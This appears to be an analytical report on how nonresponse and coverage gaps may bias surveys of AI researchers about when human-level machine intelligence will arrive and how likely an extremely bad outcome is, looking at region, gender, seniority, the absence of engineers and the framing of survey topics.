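If people from Asia answer less often and expect HLMI sooner, the published date is too late. Of the 1,609 people in the 2023 breakdown of HLMI forecasts by region, 624, or 39%, had a first degree from Asia. If such people answered at 84% of the overall rate, they made up about 46% of those invited. With a gap of 11 years between the groups, weighting them at 46% instead of 39% would make the forecast about 0.8 years earlier, moving it from 2047 to 2046.

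Even that may be an overestimate, because the 84% refers to people in Asia, while the 11 years refers to people who studied there, many of whom have since left. In the 2019 survey, 39% of respondents had a first degree from Asia but only 12% worked there. For comparison, question format made a difference of 17 years in the 2023 survey: people who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

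The regional skew may also make the results understate concern. On the 2023 question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 10% among people with Asian degrees and 5% among those with European or North American degrees.

Only 49 people gave usable forecasts in both 2016 and 2019, so they provide weak evidence about the direction of the bias. Their 2016 forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062, compared with 2058 for all the 2016 respondents, as one would expect if people with short timelines had dropped out. In 2019, the same 49 people gave a 50% chance by 2076. Dropout can't explain that change because the same people answered both times, but the change was not statistically significant.

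Women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, both good and bad. Because they answered less often, the respondents should look slightly more polarised than the people invited, but too few women were invited for this to matter much. If women were 10% of the people invited and answered at 70% of the overall rate, they made up 7% of respondents. Even if the share of people who fear a catastrophe were 20 points lower among women than among men, this shortfall would change the overall figure by only 0.6 points.

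Many readers worry more about seniority, since they might trust a famous professor's view over a doctoral student's. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between HLMI forecasts and either citations or time in the field. They also compared how many people in each group gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

| Group, 2023 | Gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
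|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

The citation groups overlap, since everyone with 10,000 citations also has 1,000. The team concludes that seniority had little effect, which is right for citations. But the share who responded falls steadily with years in the field, and among people with 20 years or more it is almost ten percentage points below the overall figure.

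That could matter to someone who wants to know what veterans think, but it hardly changes the overall figure. Suppose veterans of 20 years made up as many as a fifth of those invited, which is probably too high because the median respondent had worked in their area for five years. Suppose also that they answered at 69% of the overall rate, as highly cited experts did. Adding the missing veterans would lower the overall figure from 57.8% to about 57.1%.

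Response rates differed most by employer, but the median answer on extinction was 5% in both academia and industry.

### The same pattern outside AI

Some of these gaps may have nothing to do with AI. *Who are our experts?*, a study of who answered a survey about trials held after armed conflicts, looked up everyone invited rather than a sample. Of 415 scholars, 85 completed the survey, 41 wrote back to say they lacked the expertise, and 289 did not reply. The researchers modelled how each trait affected the chance of taking part, holding the other traits constant.

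An otherwise typical scholar had a predicted 13% chance of responding if male and 7% if female. The chance was 15% for a scholar at the 25th percentile for citations and 11% for one at the 75th. Among AI researchers, too, women and more-cited people were less likely to respond. But the citation difference among scholars disappeared in some versions of the model, and the researchers who did the analysis describe all their findings as tentative.

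One suggested explanation for why successful scholars answer less often is that they are easy to find, receive many such requests and grow tired of them. This seems likely in AI too. A well-known American researcher with recent papers at NeurIPS could have received invitations from ESPAI, UCL and Pew within a year. Women may answer less often because they have less time or are more hesitant to claim the role of expert, but the data can't separate these explanations. Women tend to be over-represented in surveys of the general public, so something about expert surveys in particular may put them off.

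The strongest predictor by far was how closely a scholar's work matched the subject. Scholars who had published on the trial in question had a 49% chance of responding, compared with 29% for those who had written mainly about the country's politics at the time and 13% for those whose work was only loosely connected. The ranges around these figures are very wide (12% to 87% for the first), but the direction is clear. This pattern is reassuring because the people who did not respond were disproportionately those who knew least about the question. The invitation named the publication that had qualified each person, so some may have noticed that it was a poor fit.

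The 41 people who wrote back gave reasons for declining, which the researchers could not have learned from public profiles. Scholars in area studies, who specialise in a particular region, were especially likely to send a reason, with a predicted chance of 39% against 7% for other disciplines. The 39% is a rough figure because the sample included few of these scholars. Several of the 41 doubted that numerical scales could capture anything as complicated as the fairness of a trial. They declined because of their opinion of the questionnaire, much like the keynote speaker who refused to answer a survey on machine intelligence.

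### What profiles leave out

A profile might show that someone works at Google, but it usually does not show whether they mainly write papers or maintain a product, and it almost never shows how busy they were the week the invitation arrived. It also does not record when they expect HLMI or how much they worry about it, so comparing profiles can miss selection by opinion, as in Case B of the earlier worked example.

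In 2016, Grace and colleagues ruled out a large bias from the traits they had measured, but acknowledged that other traits could still cause one. The calculations above also suggest no large bias from measured traits in 2023, because correcting for region, gender or seniority moves the headline figures by about a year or less, or by less than a percentage point.

Direct evidence also suggests that much of the decision to answer depends on things a profile does not contain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a May 2024 survey of researchers who had published in the same six venues and the same year as those invited to ESPAI's 2023 round. It offered about the same payment, $50, and its neutral invitation said only that the subject was related to AI. The response rate was 6.2%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. The two lists should have contained much the same mix of professors,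 students, company staff, women and men, so those traits can't explain the gap. The number of reminders, the time of year or fatigue from a similar request seven months earlier may explain it.

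## Why are engineers scarce, and would their answers differ?

Surveys of AI experts lose engineers at both the invitation and response stages. Most engineers never receive an invitation, because organisers usually build their lists from published papers and many engineers have never written one. Industry researchers, who do publish, receive invitations but accept them less often than academics.

Few surveys of AI experts record what people do in their jobs, so most of the available figures describe employers instead. ESPAI, UCL and Pew report results for people in industry or at private companies, so "industry" stands in for "engineer". The two match poorly because a scientist at Google who publishes several papers a year counts as industry, while an engineer who keeps a university's AI systems running counts as academia.

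### Engineers outside the list

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 77% of respondents to the UCL survey worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23% included government staff, so less than 23% worked for companies. That share is low both because some company staff were never emailed and because others ignored the email.

Panels of specialists tend to include even fewer people from companies. Only six of the 76 experts (7.9%) surveyed by Uuk and colleagues worked in industry, which the paper lists as a limitation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a method that usually puts the same questions to a panel over several rounds. Of its 272 experts, 227 named a type of employer, and 39 of those (17%) worked at companies, including nine at frontier AI companies. To qualify, people needed at least two years of work on AI risk or three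 substantive academic works, and most engineers probably have neither.

None of these surveys shows how many engineers are missing. To work that out, organisers would need to know how the AI workforce divides between research and engineering. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* states that its expert survey was not designed to estimate the make-up of that workforce.

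Microsoft employs more than 50,000 developers, according to *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy developers want AI to have. That is over twice the 21,800 names on ESPAI's 2023 list, but most of these developers presumably work on ordinary software. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of 121 software professionals, only nine (7%) were data scientists or machine learning engineers. If the share were the same at Microsoft, the company would have about 3,700. The sample is so small that the number could easily be anywhere from 2,000 to 7,000, and Microsoft may not be typical. But even at the low end, this one company would have about a tenth as many data scientists and machine learning engineers as there are names on ESPAI's list.

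Outsiders also can't easily measure how much company research goes unpublished. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies come to dominate AI research, their interest in secrecy could make researchers' voices harder to hear.

### Why industry researchers answer less often

Suppose that 30% of the people who didn't answer ESPAI's 2023 survey worked in industry. Industry staff were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so they would be 18% of respondents and about 28% of everyone invited. That would mean about 10% of invited industry staff answered, compared with 17% of everyone else. Pay, workload, confidentiality and old email addresses could all plausibly contribute to this gap, but only the effect of payment has been tested in an experiment.

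Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one pilot group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another of the same size. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Pew's trial of a $25 gift card led to the same decision. These trials show that money helps overall. If high salaries make the reward trivial, it should help less with company staff, but neither team reports whether it did.

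That theory is weaker than it first appears. ESPAI took a median of about 16 minutes, so $50 is worth about $188 an hour, or $390,000 a year for someone working 2,080 hours. Many researchers at leading AI companies may well earn more, but $50 should still be a reasonable offer for most engineers. However, people may not think of it as an hourly rate, and someone with a high salary may not care about an extra $50.

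Engineers may be scarce because they are too busy to respond, but these surveys haven't tested that. ESPAI sent most of its invitations on 15 October 2023 and closed on 24 October, so a researcher with a product launch that week could easily have missed it. Pew Research Center timed its survey around the academic year, which makes no obvious difference to someone who works at a company.

Confidentiality rules are also an untested explanation for the scarcity of engineers. ESPAI promised to anonymise its results, but an employee might still hesitate to give an outside group a probability that their employer's technology will cause human extinction. Some indirect evidence suggests that low response has other causes too. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), researchers invited 4,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey about AI in their work. The published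 percentages imply that the analysis covers about 331 people, or 8% of those invited, although more may have answered other parts of the survey. Few developers took part, even though they presumably had less reason to worry about revealing company secrets in a study of their own workplace.

Old addresses could make company staff look more reluctant than they are. Not all of these addresses bounce, because an abandoned university account may accept messages for years. Someone who moved from a university to a company after publishing could therefore count as an industry non-respondent without having seen the invitation. This probably isn't the whole explanation. Even if company staff who saw the email were as willing to answer as everyone else, about 43% of those invited would need to have missed it to produce the gap between 10% and 17%.

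People in industry may also think that the questions have little to do with their work, a possibility that applies to academics as well.

### Surveys that reach engineers

Researchers who study software development have found several ways to reach people who don't publish. The simplest is to work with an employer. Microsoft's staff list includes developers whether or not they have written a paper, and sampling it at random avoids favouring the well connected. But the results describe only one company, and the response rate was not high even with a complete list.

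Employers can also ask managers to distribute a survey. For *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a study of developers' trust in generative AI, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub sent the questionnaire to team leads and asked them to pass it on. The study received 343 responses and kept 238, after excluding 55 from people who didn't finish and 50 others, mostly for careless answers. Nobody knows how many developers received the link, so the response rate is unknown. Team leads who are enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to forward it.

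Survey organisers outside a company often rely on personal contacts and social media to find respondents. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) describes an unpaid survey shared with industry contacts and on LinkedIn. Unlike most surveys of AI experts, it recorded job roles. Developers or engineers made up 62% of respondents, team leads or managers 13%, and software architects or requirements engineers 8%.

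These surveys mostly cover people who use AI to write software. People who build the AI systems themselves are harder to find. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) recruited them through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, by emailing those whose profiles linked to a personal site with a public address. Thirteen took part, a response rate of 2.55%, which implies about 500 emails. Five more developers from the researchers' own network brought the total to 18. The study used interviews, which take more effort than a questionnaire, so its response rate isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's 15%.

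*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) also surveyed people who build AI systems, and recorded their roles and seniority. Of its respondents, 84% lived in Europe and 78% had at most three years' experience of creating AI systems. ESPAI's respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years. Differences in job, age and location could all help explain any disagreement between the two groups.

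These surveys focus on tools, tasks, trust and working practices, not on when HLMI will arrive or whether AI could cause human extinction. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 89% of the Microsoft developers said that AI helps them "a lot" or "quite a bit" in their daily work. In Pew's survey, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. Both groups sound favourable, but the developers were describing their own current work, while the experts were predicting how AI would affect people's work in general. We therefore can't tell from these surveys whether engineers and researchers disagree about timelines or extinction.

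### Differences between industry and academia

Comparisons between sectors are the best available substitute. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The table gives the median probability for each effect.

| Outcome of HLMI | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
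| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

People in industry were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes and no less worried about bad ones. On the separate questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was again 5% in both sectors. This is decent evidence that working for a company doesn't greatly change a published researcher's view of the risk.

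Two sectors can have the same median even if their answers differ, though, because so many people give round numbers. In the whole sample, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so about a fifth of answers were at or just above 5%. If the same was true in each sector, 30% of people in one and almost 50% in the other could have answered at least 10%, and both medians would still be 5%.

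The UCL survey also found small differences on some questions and none on others. Among academics, 47% said that companies should need explicit permission to train AI on people's text or images, compared with 43% in industry, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. When asked to name their single greatest worry, 7% of them mentioned hype and 9% mentioned jobs, compared with 4% and 7% of researchers at universities and research organisations. Almost none of the company researchers mentioned the environment, compared with 2% of the others.

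Pew found a much larger gap when it asked about companies. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. The gap over companies is unsurprising, since people may think better of their own employers, and those who distrust companies may choose to work elsewhere.

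Because of this gap, one of Pew's headline results depends on who answered. Overall, 55% of its experts lacked confidence in companies. If every expert worked for either a university or a company, and each group's percentage stayed the same, that majority would disappear once company staff made up 48% of the total. Company staff could easily exceed that share in a population that included engineers.

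*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closer to asking engineers about catastrophic risk, but it grouped them with researchers in a single option, "Industry engineer or researcher". An engineer with no papers could qualify through a year's work in machine learning, but most of the 1,090 invitations went to authors at NeurIPS, with about 100 to doctoral students and only about 20 to contacts on LinkedIn.

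The percentages in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* imply that the industry group contained about 14 people. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 3.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.27 among academics. They also agreed less that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). With so few people, a gap would need to be about 0.7 points to be distinguishable from chance, and no gap on the nine statements was that large. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, so respondents' specialism seems to matter far more than whether they work in industry or academia.

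*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* treats employees of AI companies as a separate group, alongside academic economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast for annual US economic growth was 2.5% in all five groups. This match may be due more to the question than to the employees' views, since official forecasts of around 2% give everyone a similar starting point.

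These results don't show what engineers who don't publish think. ESPAI compares people with different employers, but all of them have published at a leading venue. They have often had similar training, they read each other's papers, and some have jobs in both sectors. In the UCL sample, 93% had a graduate degree and 71% had a PhD. If opinions depend mainly on a person's employer, engineers at companies should resemble industry researchers, and the matching medians are reassuring. But if they depend on whether someone does research or keeps products running, the comparison can't show it, because it includes almost nobody who only keeps products running.

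### How far engineers could move the results

Losing industry researchers to non-response changes the overall result only slightly. In the example above, they are 28% of the people invited but 18% of respondents. If 60% of them hold some view and 50% of academics do, the survey will find that 51.8% hold it, 1 point below the 52.8% among everyone invited.

The coverage gap can matter much more. If engineers outside the list make up half of the target population, and their views differ by 10 points from those of people on the list, leaving them out shifts the overall result by 5 points. Together, the two errors come to 6 points if both missing groups differ in the same direction, and 4 if they differ in opposite directions. The next table shows the error from the coverage gap alone, which is the missing share multiplied by the difference in opinion.

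| Share of target population outside the list | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| 25% | 1.25 points | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| 80% | 4 points | 8 points | 16 points |

Neither input is known for engineers. If they differ from researchers as much as company staff differ from academics, the sector comparisons suggest that the difference could range from 4 points on training data to 21 points on trust in companies.

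We can also reverse this reasoning to ask how different engineers' answers would have to be to change a result. ESPAI's median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and 57.8% of respondents gave at least that much. Suppose that these respondents represent everyone on the list and that engineers outside it make up half of the target population. The median would fall below 5% only if fewer than 42% of those engineers gave at least 5%, about 16 points lower than the share of respondents who did. It would rise to 10% only if at least 62% of them gave 10% or more, compared with 38% of respondents. Either is possible, but both require a larger gap than the sector comparisons show on any question about catastrophic risk.

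Forecast dates are less stable. If the missing engineers expected HLMI ten years later than the people on the list, including them would move the 2023 forecast from 2047 to roughly 2052. This shift of about five years is smaller than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

### Whether engineers belong in the target population

If a survey claims to describe only researchers, leaving out engineers isn't an error. The UCL paper is about "AI researchers", and the title of ESPAI's 2023 paper refers to "AI authors". The missing engineers become a coverage gap when someone cites either paper for the views of "AI experts" or of the people who build AI.

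There is a good case for surveying only researchers when the question is about long-term progress. Grace and colleagues value their respondents' familiarity with the technology and experience of how it has advanced. An engineer who maintains a shop's recommendation system may know no more about the route to HLMI than other programmers. If such engineers far outnumber researchers, a survey that counted everyone equally would mostly report the views of people who don't follow the research.

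The case for including engineers is stronger when the questions concern practical work. ESPAI asked when AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project. People who do this work probably understand its difficulties better than someone who publishes on learning theory. Engineers also see how AI systems fail once customers start using them, so excluding engineers from a survey about current harms or workable safety rules would lose a lot of relevant knowledge.

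O'Donovan and colleagues also cite an idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. If engineers are the closest, surveys of authors may make the field look more confident than it is. But researchers could equally claim to be closest, and the UCL survey can't settle the question because it has no separate group of engineers.

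Some of the people who know most about the most advanced systems, both engineers and researchers, work at a few companies and can't publish what they know. Adding engineers to the list in proportion to their numbers would still give this small group very little influence on the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, partly avoids this by giving industry a fixed quarter of the total weight.

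## Does the apparent relevance of a survey decide who answers?

Perceived relevance is how far an invited person thinks the questions concern their own work, knowledge or interests. An engineer may see a survey about machines that outperform people at every task as a distraction from work, and a mathematician who studies why neural networks learn may feel the same about a questionnaire on licensing rules. Researchers who study surveys of the public have a theory of how perceived relevance affects the decision to answer, and have tested it in several experiments. For AI experts, the direct evidence is limited to a few people's stated reasons, some uneven response rates, and counts of who left partway through.

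### How people weigh an invitation

*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) proposes that people give different weight to the features of a survey request, such as its topic, sponsor, reward and length. *Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys* (Boyle, Berman and colleagues, 2019) divides the effect of each feature into three parts. Leverage is how much the person cares about the feature, valence is whether it attracts or deters them, and salience is how prominent the invitation makes it. A feature with no salience has no effect, however much the person cares about it. Leverage-saliency theory grew out of watching expert interviewers, who work out what matters to each person and talk about that. An organiser who sends one email to 20,000 researchers has to stress the same features to everyone.

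In an invented example, each feature of a survey has a score for each person, positive if it attracts them and negative if it puts them off. People answer if the scores of the features they notice add up to more than zero. The invitation always states the reward and the length, but the organiser can choose whether to mention that the survey is about human-level AI.

| Invited person | Topic | Reward | Length | Total if topic announced | Total if topic hidden |
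|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher worried about advanced AI | +4 | +1 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Researcher who thinks such forecasts are nonsense | −4 | +3 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Doctoral student with a mild interest | +1 | +3 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Engineer with a product to ship | −1 | +1 | −3 | −3 | −2 |

The response rate is the same whether the survey states its topic or hides it, because two of the four people answer each time. But when the topic is hidden, the sceptic answers instead of the worried researcher. The engineer doesn't answer in either case, mainly because of the time it takes.

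Singer says in *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation* that people take part in a survey when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. Leverage-saliency theory adds that people can weigh only the benefits and costs they have noticed.

### Experiments on topic interest

In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) tested three predictions of the theory: that people cooperate more on topics that interest them, that money reduces this effect, and that the effect can distort a survey's main results. They sampled five populations with known connections to particular topics, and varied the topic (five versions) and the incentive (two versions). In *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*, Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues (2009) cite the experiment as evidence that people respond more readily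 when the topic interests them.

Boyle and colleagues point out that the design was limited because it compared different people with one another and measured their interest only indirectly. Groves and his co-authors knew this, but thought the ideal test, sending the same person several independent requests, was practically impossible.

Tourangeau and colleagues describe a more striking result, which Groves and another team reported in 2006. The team posted a questionnaire to members of the American Birding Association, contributors to the World Wildlife Fund, and members of the public, presenting it to some people as a survey about birds and to others as one about the design of indoor shopping malls. The birders answered the bird version at much higher rates than the other two groups. Wildlife contributors who answered the bird version were also much more likely to report going bird-watching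 in the past year than those who answered the mall version, presumably because contributors who like birds were more willing to answer a survey about them. Enclosing $2 with the questionnaire weakened this link.

The bird version had a large picture of a bird on its cover, which probably reminded people of outings they would otherwise have forgotten. Some of the difference may come from better memory rather than from who answered. The 2006 paper included several experiments that varied the topic, and only this one found a significant effect.

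Tourangeau and colleagues then ran their own test and found almost no evidence that a survey's apparent relevance affects who answers. They surveyed 3,000 members of two online panels and asked, among other things, how important they considered issues such as crime prevention and gun control. A month later they invited the same people to a second, apparently unconnected survey, and randomly varied its stated topic, length and fictitious sponsor.

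| What the invitation stated | Completed the second survey |
|---|---|
| Topic: crime prevention | 67.8% |
| Topic: gun control policies | 67.0% |
| Sponsor: National Center for the Study of Crime | 68.0% |
| Sponsor: National Coalition of Gun Owners | 66.0% |
| Sponsor: National Coalition for Victims of Gun Violence | 68.2% |
| Length: 5 minutes | 69.9% |
| Length: 20 minutes | 65.4% |
| Length: not stated | 67.6% |

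Only the gap between 5 and 20 minutes was larger than chance would easily explain. People who had rated the topic as important were no more likely to answer than others, and respondents had about the same views on gun control as non-respondents.

This is good evidence about panel members, but they are an odd group for studying reluctance, because they had signed up to receive surveys and had already accepted an invitation that most of the people contacted ignored. The two topics were also similar. An unsolicited email to an AI researcher is probably more like the bird questionnaire.

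People say they are much more likely to answer a survey if its topic is important to them. Boyle and colleagues asked nearly 2,000 members of an American mobile panel about government surveys on seven topics. If the topic was very important to them, 47% said they would definitely take part, compared with 10% if it was somewhat important and 5% or 6% if it was unimportant. Boyle and colleagues used a market research rule of thumb, which assumes that 90% of people who say "definitely" and 45% of those who say "probably" do what they say. This gives estimated response rates of 58% for very important topics and 10% to 13% for unimportant ones.

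Keusch's *The role of topic interest and topic salience* cites a German survey in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important reason for taking part. Both surveys covered only people who answer surveys and relied on their accounts of their own behaviour. The panel members in the gun-control experiment might well have said that an interesting topic was important to them too.

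### Relevance to different kinds of AI expert

No published survey of AI experts seems to have varied its stated topic at random, so we can only infer the effect of relevance from who answered. Selection by relevance does not always distort the results. If a theorist ignores a policy survey because they know little about policy, the survey loses an uninformed answer, and the results change only if theorists tend to hold different views from everyone else. The scholars of post-conflict trials selected themselves in roughly this way, since those who had published on the trial in question were the most likely to answer.

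Non-response is a harder problem for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because people's views on when it will arrive may affect whether they answer. Someone who believes HLMI is centuries away may see no point in a survey about its arrival. If many such people don't respond, the published date will be earlier than if everyone surveyed had answered.

The response rates in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, are consistent with this. The survey went to four groups and defined HLMI more loosely than ESPAI later did, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

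| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |

The group most committed to general AI had the highest response rate and gave the earliest date. It made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, and its median date, 2040, was also the median for the whole sample. But relevance is only one possible cause of the difference in response rates. The first two groups had attended conferences that the organisers ran or hosted, so they knew who was writing to them, while the Greek researchers got the request through a mailing list rather than a personal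 email.

Better evidence comes from the philosophy conference, where about 15 of the 88 people had come for a workshop on the web and philosophy. Some of the non-respondents were from this workshop. The workshop attendees knew the organisers as well as the others did, but the survey's subject was further from their own. If none of the 15 answered, the response rate among the remaining 73 was 59%, not far below the general-AI group's 65%.

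Replies were also uneven within a single field in *Expert Survey*, the 2025 survey on reliability and security. Invitations were spread evenly, but 29 of the 105 research areas received too few ratings to analyse, while 16 of the 53 respondents rated work on detecting hidden capabilities in models. The organisers suggest that machine-learning academics may have favoured topics popular in their field, and that personal networks or forwarded links may have contributed.

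Perceived relevance could also explain some of the unevenness. For each area on its list, including the theory of optimisation, the survey asked whether solving the core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. A theorist may never have thought about their work in those terms. However, the instructions encouraged people to rate only areas they knew, and the replies were anonymous, so the organisers can't tell which specialists didn't take part.

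### Reasons people give for refusing

Few people explain why they ignored a survey invitation, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did. Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research and the author of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), was the keynote speaker who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's "biased questionnaire." He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even writing such a questionnaire was a waste of time.

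Müller and Bostrom expected such objections. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might associate the survey with a particular camp, and in their letter they asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But they also said in the letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. A sceptic could easily have guessed the organisers' interests from the title.

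Scientific American spoke to three researchers invited to ESPAI's 2023 round. Only one, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had refused because of the questions, which he read first. He complained that many took an existential-risk perspective and that some required people to assume that HLMI will eventually be built.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, generally doesn't respond to strangers who email asking for more work, and ignored the invitation for that reason. Mitchell suspects that surveys therefore attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, objecting that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

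Van Erven and Dietterich have similar complaints, but only van Erven's answers are in the results, so disliking the questions doesn't always keep people from answering, at least the first time. Someone who regrets taking part may well refuse the next invitation, which matters because AI Impacts now runs the survey every year. But a journalist chose these three people for an article about criticism of the survey, so we can't tell from them how common any of these reasons is.

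AI Impacts tried to collect reasons more systematically in 2024 by including a link where people could explain why they were declining. Out of tens of thousands of people, 12 used it. Two of them declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research: advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

Two out of 12 is 17%, but with so few replies the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 48%. People with a grievance may also be more likely to click on such a link. AI Impacts suggests that opinion might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks even this is unlikely and expects little effect on the results. It also warns that other reasons are hard to interpret. Someone who "doesn't have time" might have found time for a subject that worried them, and the same could be true of Mitchell.

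In the 2023 results, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose that 10% of non-respondents refused because of their opinions, that all of them would have answered below 5%, and that the other non-respondents were like the respondents. The share giving at least 5% would then be about 53% of everyone invited, and the median would still be 5%. The median would fall below 5% if such refusers made up about 16% of non-respondents. That is uncomfortably close to two out of 12, but the assumption that all of them would have answered below 5% is extreme.

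### Hiding the topic

If people refuse because of the topic, organisers can leave it out of the invitation. ESPAI's 2023 emails described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The emails for the 2024 survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* revealed only that the survey was related to AI.

When an invitation is vague, the decision to answer depends less on the topic and more on the reward, the length and the sender's name. This limits selection by opinion, but it also removes a reason to answer for people who would have cared about the subject. The 2024 survey's response rate was 6.2%, less than half of ESPAI's. Vagueness alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because both invitations were vague. The 2024 survey took a median of 30 minutes, about twice as long as ESPAI, for the same $50, which may have put people off if they knew the length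 in advance.

To measure how a vague invitation affects who answers, organisers would have to name the topic to a random half of the people they invite. Pew Research Center did the opposite of ESPAI and rewrote its invitation to stress the topic's importance, but it made other changes at about the same time, so the effect of the new wording is unknown.

ESPAI's topic is not completely hidden, either. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the emails included links to past surveys and some of the organisers' names and affiliations. AI Impacts replies that the links do not emphasise extinction. In 2023 they led to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is about timelines, and to a long page on the 2022 round, where extinction comes up only some way down. But some researchers already know the topic because they have read about earlier rounds in the press or taken part in one. The topic probably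 becomes better known with each round. Adding four venues in 2023 helped offset this by bringing in many people who had never received the survey.

In 2022, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, also sent invitations with different combinations of organization names and logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Response rates varied more with the organizations named, but in no sensible pattern. Naming Oxford alone got an especially high response rate, while naming it together with its own Future of Humanity Institute got an especially low one.

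Grace describes this as an attempt to raise the response rate, not a careful experiment, since the batches were tiny and other parts of the invitation changed too. The result still agrees with the gun-control experiment, in which the sponsor's name hardly affected the response rate. But similar response rates don't prove that the same kinds of people answered, as the invented example above shows.

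Describing a survey vaguely may also keep the description from influencing the answers. In the gun-control experiment, people who received the "crime prevention" invitation expressed slightly more support for gun control than those whose invitation named gun control. Tourangeau and colleagues argue that people use a survey's description to interpret its questions and work out what answer would be useful. An email announcing a survey on "extinction risk from AI" could therefore change the answers even if the same people took part.

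### People who leave after seeing the questions

Hiding a survey's topic only delays people's decision about whether to answer, because they learn the topic once they open the survey. If the questions put off many sceptics, some of them should quit at that point, and organisers can count how many people do.

In 2023, 3,270 people opened ESPAI, and 492 of them (15%) answered nothing. According to AI Impacts, they could see at most three pages of questions before they had to answer something, and only the third page mentions human extinction, so many had probably left before reaching it. If all 492 had answered, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome would have fallen below 5% only if about 463 of them had given it less than 5%. That is very unlikely, because many people open a survey and close it again because they are busy.

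Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 2,650 (95%) finished. AI Impacts argues that this also suggests few sceptics stayed away because they guessed what the survey contained. If many had, others who hadn't guessed should have left when they saw the questions, and hardly anyone did. The argument is sensible, but people who recognise the survey and avoid it may object to it more strongly than those who have never heard of it. Someone ten minutes into a survey that pays $50 also has a good reason to finish, whatever they think of the questions.

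The 2022 round is harder to defend, because only 536 of its 738 respondents (73%) finished. AI Impacts bases its reassurance on the 2023 figures, when 5% dropped out. Even if those dropouts were all less worried than everyone who finished, the true median on the extinction questions at the end of the survey would be about the 47th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5%. In 2022, the same worst case would put the true median at about the 31st percentile. That would be below 5% if the answers were spread roughly as they were in 2023, when 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance.

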